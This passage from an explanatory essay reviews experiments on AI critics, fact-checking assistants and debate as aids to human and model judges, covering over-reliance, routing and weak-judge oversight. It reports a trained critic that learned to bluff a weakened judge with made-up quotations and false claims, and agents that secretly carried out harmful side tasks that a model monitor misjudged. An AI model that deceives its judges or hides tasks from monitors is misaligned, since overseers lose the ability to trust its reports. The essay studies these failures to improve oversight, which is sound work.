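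The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and most of the planted issues were maintenance problems such as duplicated code. Only 22% of the planted issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were defects in what the code does. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. Even so, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a benchmark of code-review agents published in October 2026, cited this as its controlled experiment on how automatic reviews affect human reviewers.

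### Court files with quotations

A larger experiment from July 2026 showed a clearer benefit. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment against them, but its staff should first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Staff often miss defects. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

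In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant by prompting GPT-4.1, without any critic training. It checks a file of about 55 pages against seven requirements. For each one, it reports whether the file meets it and explains why, with quotations. A program confirms that each quotation appears in the file. The team randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without this assistant, for up to ten minutes per case.

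Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the students took 25.9% less time per requirement. The biggest gains came on requirements that involve searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. A quotation helps most with these requirements because students can quickly check it instead of searching for the fact themselves.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall figures imply the following totals for the five requirements that had any defects:

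| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 67 of 89 | 75 of 89 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected | about 128 | about 70 |

Students were suspicious reviewers when they worked without help, and the assistant often showed students evidence they had overlooked. The gain in defects caught is less certain because six of the eight extra catches came from a single requirement. The software also marked unfinished items as satisfied when time ran out, which would have put slower reviewers at a disadvantage.

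The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students using it did slightly better than the assistant alone on six, though the difference was not statistically significant. As with CriticGPT, people added little to what the assistant achieved alone. The students were new to this work, but the unaided ones had a checklist and more than twice the four minutes that court staff spend on a case, so the assistant might help more in a real court.

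### Research papers and proofs

Peer reviewers miss many errors that a critic could find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted in manuscripts, and training them helped little.

The largest randomised test of AI help with finding errors in research found that it didn't help. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social-science study with its data and code. Each team had seven hours to reproduce some of the study's results, look for coding errors and test whether the conclusions held up under other methods. Some of the studies had errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public, such as incorrectly merged datasets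 or code that didn't match the method in the article.

Teams using ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without AI (91% against 94%), but they found significantly fewer major coding errors. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did even worse. In an earlier working paper from the project, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams*, the difference between the two kinds of AI team was 0.4 major errors per team.

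The teams used ChatGPT as a general assistant, and nobody had trained or set it up to list errors. Asking it questions and reading its replies may have left them less time to read the code. The teams also worked between February and November 2024, so the article, published in May 2026, describes much weaker models than researchers use now. The result is still a warning that access to a capable model doesn't automatically improve error finding.

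Two larger experiments studied AI help with peer review, but not with finding errors. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system criticised the reviews, not the papers. It mostly asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific. It rarely told them they had misunderstood something, because it was allowed to do so only when it could quote a passage that proved it.

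Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The team had chosen these pairs from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% figure doesn't describe the average effect of receiving feedback. The share of papers accepted did not change significantly. The feedback evidently made some reviews clearer, but the experiment did not measure whether reviewers found more errors in the papers.

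*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing. The policies led to almost identical scores and decisions, but this is very weak evidence about critics, because even the permissive policy forbade asking a model to criticise the paper, as a critic would. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a forbidden use.

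The evidence that critics help people grade mathematical proofs is weaker. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) graded several hundred AI-written proofs before they began to receive summaries of possible errors, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They reported that the summaries made them much faster and better at spotting errors. But this is the judges' own impression, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

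### Averages can hide lost corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Their work extends a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*. In all, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Instead of critiques, some raters saw up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order, and others saw the task divided into smaller questions, most of which the model had already answered.

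The team combined the judgements of three raters on each item. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the possible answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. The effects were much larger on some individual tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, but the possible answers lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

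Shi and colleagues also separated the items that the model got right on its own from those it got wrong.

| Type of help | Change when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers, from Claude Sonnet | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions, from Gemini | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Raters with help therefore corrected far fewer of the model's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so they do not establish that the help caused the drop. A critique might also affect raters differently from a suggested answer, since it gives them a reason to doubt the answer they are reviewing. But the same drop could occur with a critic that misses an error or invents one, and an average over all answers would not show it.

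## When does a critic mislead the person it is helping?

A critic can mislead a reviewer by inventing an error, and the reviewer may then reject a sound answer. It can also miss an error, and the reviewer may take the lack of criticism as a sign that the answer is sound. Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's view when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without help. Under-reliance means dismissing help that is right.

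Average accuracy can hide both unless researchers split their results by whether the assistant was right, as Shi and colleagues did. Suppose a critic is right about 80 of 100 answers. Working alone, a rater judges 60 of those 80 correctly and 14 of the other 20, for a total of 74. With the critic, the rater judges 76 of the 80 correctly but only 6 of the 20, for a total of 82. The rater is more accurate overall but now misjudges 14 of the 20 answers the critic is wrong about, up from 6.

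In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study that Shi and colleagues extended, Jain and colleagues measure under-reliance as how often raters are wrong when the assistant is right. They measure over-reliance by checking whether, when the assistant is wrong, raters with its help make more mistakes than raters without it. This comparison is necessary because sentences that an AI misjudges are often hard for people too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) more simply counts every failure to detect an error in the AI's output as over-reliance, even when the reader would have missed the error anyway.

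### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The DeepMind study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned for the task, split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim held and gave an overall verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of outputs that agreed with the majority as a measure of the AI's confidence.

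The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual raters recruited online managed 75.1%. A majority vote among several raters reached 80.6%, still well below the AI. But people did better on the sentences where the AI was least sure. The team accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those, people beat the AI by 71.3% to 60.5%. The gain in overall accuracy from routing cases this way is

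$$\text{gain} = \text{share sent to people} \times (\text{people's accuracy} - \text{AI's accuracy})$$

with both accuracies measured on the cases sent to people. Here the share is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, and the difference is 10.8 points, so the gain is about 1.6 points. That lifts the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain might be a little smaller on new sentences, because the team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which it reported the results.

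Routing works only if the AI's confidence identifies cases on which people do better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on eight datasets with GPT-5-mini. The model alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best combination scored 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were.

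On the three datasets about deceptive or manipulative AI behaviour, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. One of these datasets contains records of AI agents, some of which secretly carried out a harmful task alongside their assigned one. The model misjudged about 40% of the records while remaining highly confident. This is discouraging for oversight because a good way of choosing which cases people review could have helped on two of the three datasets, where people's mistakes were less similar to the model's than on the other datasets.

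### Nine ways to show the same findings

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 uncertain sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. One group of raters worked alone, and nine other groups each saw a different display of the assistant's output. The table groups these nine displays and gives the accuracy of individual raters. The 71.3% in the first row matches the earlier majority-vote figure only by coincidence.

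| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Reasoning without a verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Overall verdict alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
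| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The quotations, which the team calls evidence, gave the best balance. They helped when the AI was right, and when it was wrong, raters who saw them did slightly better than raters working alone, though the difference could be chance. Reasoning without a verdict and the verdict alone also helped when the AI was right, but raters who saw either one did slightly worse when it was wrong, though these differences could also be chance. Only the quotations significantly raised average accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The opposing arguments may have failed because they gave raters twice as much text to read as any other display and because the model had no training in arguing both sides.

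Adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations produced the most over-reliance. Raters who saw all three averaged 69.8% accuracy, which implies that when the AI was wrong, they judged only about 45% of sentences correctly, compared with 61.5% for raters working alone. The display raised accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, the display would raise average accuracy wherever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, average accuracy would rise by 13 points, but raters would still miss more than half of the AI's mistakes.

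This may explain why the court assistant in the previous section, which was more accurate than unaided students, did well even though it gave verdicts with reasons. Worledge and colleagues found some over-reliance, where students followed wrong recommendations on items that unaided students had judged correctly. But the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

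Warnings and bonus pay did little to reduce over-reliance on the AI in the DeepMind study. Every display carried a warning that the information could be misleading. In a further test, the team offered to double raters' hourly pay if they judged at least 80% of sentences correctly. Without AI help, raters offered the bonus correctly judged 67% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, up from 61%, so the bonus seems to have made them try harder. But it did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

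To measure the full benefit of the quotations, the team collected more ratings from people who could see them. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked unaided.

### Practice changed the result

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of that two-point gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. A later round with the same pool of raters supports this explanation. Unaided individuals now judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer helped them significantly, and seeing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

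| What practised raters saw | Total accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Experienced raters without help came within a point of the best earlier result, even though the majority votes in this round used fewer ratings per sentence. A display that helps beginners can hinder the same people once they know the task, so a developer who gives raters an assistant should keep one group working without it and repeat the comparison as the raters gain experience.

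### From a fact-checker to a critic

A critique argues for a verdict, so it most resembles the displays that misled raters in the DeepMind study. If that result carries over, a critic would be safer if it gave readers evidence for judging the answer and left the conclusion to them. The evidence could be an input on which a program supposedly fails, or the source passage that a summary supposedly misrepresents. CriticGPT's quotations come from the answer under review, so they show where an alleged error is but don't help readers check whether it is real.

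There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over fully. The fact-checker could judge a sentence accurate, so it could argue at length for a false one. A critic that only lists flaws can't do that, and when it misses an error, it can mislead the reader only by failing to mention it. The errors it invents also tend to lead the reader to reject an answer, which is harmful but usually less dangerous than approving a bad one.

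The raters in the study also worked on sentences chosen because the AI was unsure about them, and its verdicts on these were wrong about 40% of the time. A critic that comments on every answer may be right much more often, and programmers can run code to test a claim. People working with CriticGPT evidently rejected some of the errors it invented. To find out whether they also deleted comments about real errors, researchers would have to report the results for true and false comments separately.

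### When the AI is the better judge

Before the current generation of models, people with AI help usually did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of the evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores.

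| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| … where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| … where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Two experiments in the review, which shared a design, illustrate the last two rows. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This fits the DeepMind study, in which people improved accuracy only after routing had selected sentences that they judged more accurately than the AI. If critics become better at finding errors than reviewers are, giving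 a reviewer the final say may well lower accuracy on average. A developer might still want such a reviewer, for instance to catch a policy that has learned to fool the critic.

The review found losses (−0.27) on tasks where people choose among a fixed set of options, as a rater does when comparing answers. It found a small gain on tasks where people create content, although this could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

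That average may combine two opposite effects. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same research. Explanations were associated with better results than either people or the AI achieved alone when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they did not. This pattern is tentative because it comes from comparing studies that may differ in other ways. It matters for critics because a rater who grades essays or research reports seldom finds out whether a criticism was valid, and so has little chance to learn when to trust the critic.

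### Anchoring on the first opinion

Anchoring is the tendency of an early number or opinion to pull later judgments towards it. A critique could anchor a reviewer who reads it before forming a view, even if every comment in it is true, because it directs attention to some features of the answer and away from others.

There is very little direct evidence that people anchor on an AI-written review. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.1 write a detailed critique, without a rating, of one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Four people read the critique and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The conference's four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

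Wang and colleagues offer anchoring as one possible explanation for the narrower range. But the study had one paper, four raters and no control group, and two of the raters never opened the paper. Raters who work from the same summary of a paper's strengths and weaknesses are likely to give similar scores even without anchoring. Three of the four thought the critique had improved their work, but reviewers' impressions can't settle whether it did.

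Xu and colleagues saw a similar tendency when they showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People tended to prefer the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, where people most needed to disagree with it. The team describes this as overreliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind definition, because people did no worse on the second group of questions than they had without help.

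### Showing sources instead of arguments

Evidence beyond the DeepMind study also supports giving people sources. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife research. The team had replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible false ones. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates.

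| What participants saw | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 84% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 98% | about 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (81% to 86%), so the average again did not show the effect. The explanations made people faster and less critical, while the paragraphs made them slightly too suspicious. The gap in acceptance was largest for answers that summarised or listed several points, which are harder to check than a place name.

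The team had told the model that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, so it was closer to an advocate than to a critic. A critic argues against an answer, and might instead make people reject too many right ones. Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other participants did. A developer who only asks raters how much they trust a critic could therefore miss its influence on them.

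Sources are also slower to use. In the DeepMind study, every display increased the time raters spent on each sentence, and those with only search results or quotations were among the slowest. Many errors, such as a flaw in a proof or in the design of an experiment, have no source to quote and can only be shown by argument.

### Asking for a judgment first

A reviewer who writes down a verdict before seeing the critique can't anchor that verdict on the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Tufano and colleagues apply the same idea when they suggest showing developers an automatic review only after the developers' own first pass.

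Making people think before they accept AI output does not always have a clear effect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tests several ways of doing this with people who use AI to plan and draft documents. One exercise, called "Assumptions", seemed to help people judge whether the plans and drafts contained errors, but it no longer had a consistent advantage once the analysis accounted for differences between participants. The task also made a substantial difference to the results.

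Recording a reviewer's verdict before they read the critique is still useful, because it shows which judgments the critique changed. Suppose 100 reviewers judge a flawed answer and 40 of them reject it. If 55 reject it after reading the critique, the critique may have corrected 15 reviewers, or it may have corrected 25 and misled 10 who had been right. Telling these cases apart requires each reviewer's verdicts from before and after. But reviewing every answer in full without the critique first uses up most of the time that a critic could save. A developer could reduce this work by requiring first verdicts only on a random sample.

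### Planting errors to test reviewers

Developers can also insert known mistakes into a critic's output and see whether reviewers object. *EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test of an AI system that judges videos of teaching. Experts caught 44% of the inserted mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of the false positives (reports of something that isn't there) and 40% of the false negatives (failures to report something that is). If critics are similar, reviewers will find it easier to reject an invented error than to notice one the critic missed.

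The experts did not always act on the mistakes they noticed. They revised 21% of their ratings when the system's output contained a planted mistake and 17% when the output was correct. A developer who trains on the ratings would therefore get little benefit from much of the experts' scepticism.

The catch rate measures how alert the experts were, but it doesn't show that planted mistakes made them more alert. It also needs a comparison with unaided reviewers, because some errors are hard to see. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted in a paper. If reviewers with a critic also missed that flaw, their miss would be weak evidence that they relied too much on the critic.

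For a critic, the test would need to plant two kinds of mistake, by adding a false comment to some critiques and removing a true comment about a known error from others. Telling reviewers afterwards which planted mistakes they missed would give them the feedback that was associated with better results in the reanalysis. Warning them in advance that some comments are false might also help, but it could make them dismiss true comments, so the developer would have to count both the false comments they accept and the true ones they dismiss.

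## Does a critic help when the judge is another model?

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human rater, and its judgments become the policy's reward. A critic can give this judge specific claims to check.

Researchers usually pick a judge weaker than the policy. Developers may well use their previous model to train the next one, which Kenton and colleagues call a natural way for AI development to proceed. A weak judge is also a cheap substitute for a person supervising a more capable system. Before 2026, debates between models had mainly helped weak judges when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain from training the debaters.

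### Weak judges of programs and puzzles

In the main recent study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything. The study used 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Both have exact answers, so the team could tell when a judge was wrong. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model wrote both the answer and the critique, and the weaker model judged the answer. The gap was sometimes large. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

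The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The team compared using a critic with "consultancy", in which the policy defends its own answer with no critic. Collecting a critique and a verdict on every program cost about $21 for one pair of models, which is one reason researchers like model judges.

The study scored judges by macro-F1. For each kind of answer, right and wrong, F1 combines precision and recall:

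$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Suppose 60.8% of answers are right and a judge approves every answer. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

The scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. The last column is calculated from the critics' published error rates.

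| Policy and critic → judge | Answer alone | With policy's defence | With critique | Full debate | Critic's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5, puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
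| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Critiques helped the first three judges a great deal, and those judges' critics were much better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones. Critiques hardly helped the last two judges, whose critics were no better or worse than they were at this. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic must have a "usable advantage" over the judge. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

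Debate improved on consultancy mostly because judges rejected more wrong answers. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge wrongly approved 16.0% of all programs with consultancy and 8.7% with debate, and the two puzzle judges improved by similar amounts. Compared with seeing the answer alone, however, Opus 4.5 gained by rejecting fewer right answers. It wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers without a critique and 0.8% with one. The critic helped by agreeing with right answers, which a critic limited to raising objections cannot do.

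A commenter on the summary pointed out that macro-F1 can favour a judge that answers yes and no about equally often, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which were also higher than under consultancy for the first three pairs, by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points.

The summary adds three pairs tested on mathematics and counts two of them as successes. One of these is doubtful, because the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 in full debate and also 0.75 when it saw the answer alone. With consultancy it scored 0.68 because the policy's defence misled it, and debate only brought the score back to where it had been. Critiques clearly raised the score above the answer-alone level for four of the eight combinations of models and subject.

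### Does the judge check the critique or copy it?

In one programming problem, the task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the total can't be less than 2n − 1. The policy's program rejected only totals below n. Without the critic, the Qwen judge traced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a new case with three nodes and a requested total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

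The gpt-oss judge failed a similar test. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The critic named this input, although it misquoted the program's output. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and note whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The gpt-oss judge had checked 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but 16% when it also saw a critique. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share fell from 61% to 25%. The three judges that gained from critiques had checked at least 97% of their correct verdicts when they saw a critique. No person verified these labels, so the large contrasts are more reliable than the exact rates.

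Even the successful judges may have copied the critic's verdicts more than they checked its arguments. With a critique, each judge's score was within about 0.03 of the score for the critic's own verdicts. When the team replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, the judge's score on answers alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but its score with critiques stayed at 0.85. If the judge were weighing the critic's arguments, a more capable judge should have made more of a difference. The original judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are largely "rubber stamping".

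If so, a developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdicts as the reward. A judge is needed mainly because the critic might be biased or trying to win, but this experiment gave the critic no incentive to mislead.

The benefit also depends on how badly the judge does without help. The original instructions told judges to distrust the policy's defence and look for a failing input. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge did better on its own when these instructions were removed, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.073. With the stronger judge, the lead was 0.033 under the original instructions and 0.019 under the simpler ones, the latter too small to distinguish from chance. The simpler instructions lowered the scores of the gpt-oss judge, so neither version was best for every judge.

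### A critic that wins by objecting

The risk is greater when the critic gains from every rejection, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose 70% of answers are right. A critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If it objects, the chance that the answer is right falls from 70% to about 13%:

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.05}{0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.80} \approx 0.13$$

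If a critic objects to every answer, its objection is no evidence that an answer is wrong. The chance that the answer is right therefore stays at 70% unless the judge can check the critic's claims. A judge that can't check them but still counts the objection against the answer will reject correct answers.

If the policy can reply to the critic, it can expose a false objection, for instance by quoting the line that the critic misread. In two-sided debate, two models defend different answers from the start, so each has to defend an answer that its opponent can attack, while a critic only has to create doubt about one answer. But if researchers assign the answers, one debater must argue for a false one, and a weak judge may find that debater more persuasive.

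Kenton and colleagues tested whether a reply helped during training. In their main experiment, where the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, adding a reply made no difference. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to bluff by making up quotations, falsely claiming that the policy had misread the problem and writing its claims in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed.

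When the policy could reply to the critic, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics. Its verdicts stayed accurate for longer, and the policy became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. The policy's replies also used poor tactics, such as writing in capitals and accusing the critic of misconduct.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from speeches after the first critique. For the three pairs that gained from critiques, full debate gave the same verdict as a single critique at least 94% of the time, and on code it cost nearly three times as much. The two results are compatible because Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree and had not been trained to win, so there were fewer bluffs for a reply to expose. A single critique is better value for grading a fixed set of answers, but a reply may be worth adding when training rewards the critic for objecting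 and the judge is weak.

A policy can still improve when the critic misleads the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge often accepted them as real, yet the policy's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Presumably, right solutions still received more votes than wrong ones on average, which is enough for training to improve the policy.

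Rewarding the critic for honesty may not be enough either. The team trained a critic on fixed solutions and used the true answers to reward it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify the solutions when it acted as the judge. The team suggests that the judge responded to critiques too little, or too inconsistently, for the critic to learn from it.

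### When people and models judge the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested two-sided debates on human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

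The study collected decisions from 507 people, each of whom saw one debate or consultancy session, and over 75,000 decisions from models. The models had no instructions to hold any particular belief. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one shown if debate made no difference, corrected for the number of tests.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
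|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Consultancy, in which one model argued for an assigned statement and the judge asked questions, did not significantly change human judges' accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after, p = 1.0). When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, consultancy lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

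The human result is encouraging but weaker than it first appears. The 507 people were split across five conditions, with only 92 in this one, judging by the percentages. With samples this small, their final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance or than the final 48.8% after consultancy. They also started unusually low compared with the 48.5% average across all conditions, so chance may account for part of the rise. A second group's improvement after reading debates, from 52.0% to 63.0%, gives the result some support, but it was not significant after correction (p = 0.118).

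The comparison with models is harder to interpret because most of them had already learned the facts and had little room to improve. Four of the five commercial models also finished at least 27 points above people, so a developer who only wanted correct verdicts would have chosen the models, with or without a debate.

Carro and colleagues tried to give the model judges similar starting points by instructing half of them to hold a false belief about the topic and half to hold a true one, and accuracy then started near 50%. Debate raised it significantly for two models, from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. It made no significant difference for the other three commercial models, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor imitation of a person's mistake, because the model has to reconcile the instruction with what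 it learned in training and with another instruction to revise the belief if the arguments are strong.

Using more model judges did not reliably improve accuracy. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%, because copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer even when their own was right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different models with different personas.

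### Are model judges a fair proxy for people?

Using a model as the judge tests a critic directly when a model will do the judging in practice, as in RLAIF. As a substitute for human judges, a model has several problems. It may already be able to answer the question without the critic, as in Carro and colleagues' study. It may miss the same errors as the critic, which is a risk in Elasky and colleagues' study because all the judges came from the same model family as their critics. Small changes in the judge's instructions can halve the measured benefit of a critic.

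Critics could be either more or less useful to people than to model judges. A programmer can run the code that a critic flags, while the model judges in these experiments had to work out what the code would do without running it, and sometimes made up the results. But people get tired and may not have the patience to check a long trace. The raters who worked with CriticGPT deleted many of its false claims, while the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's study followed wrong verdicts, so people are not consistently more gullible or more careful than models.

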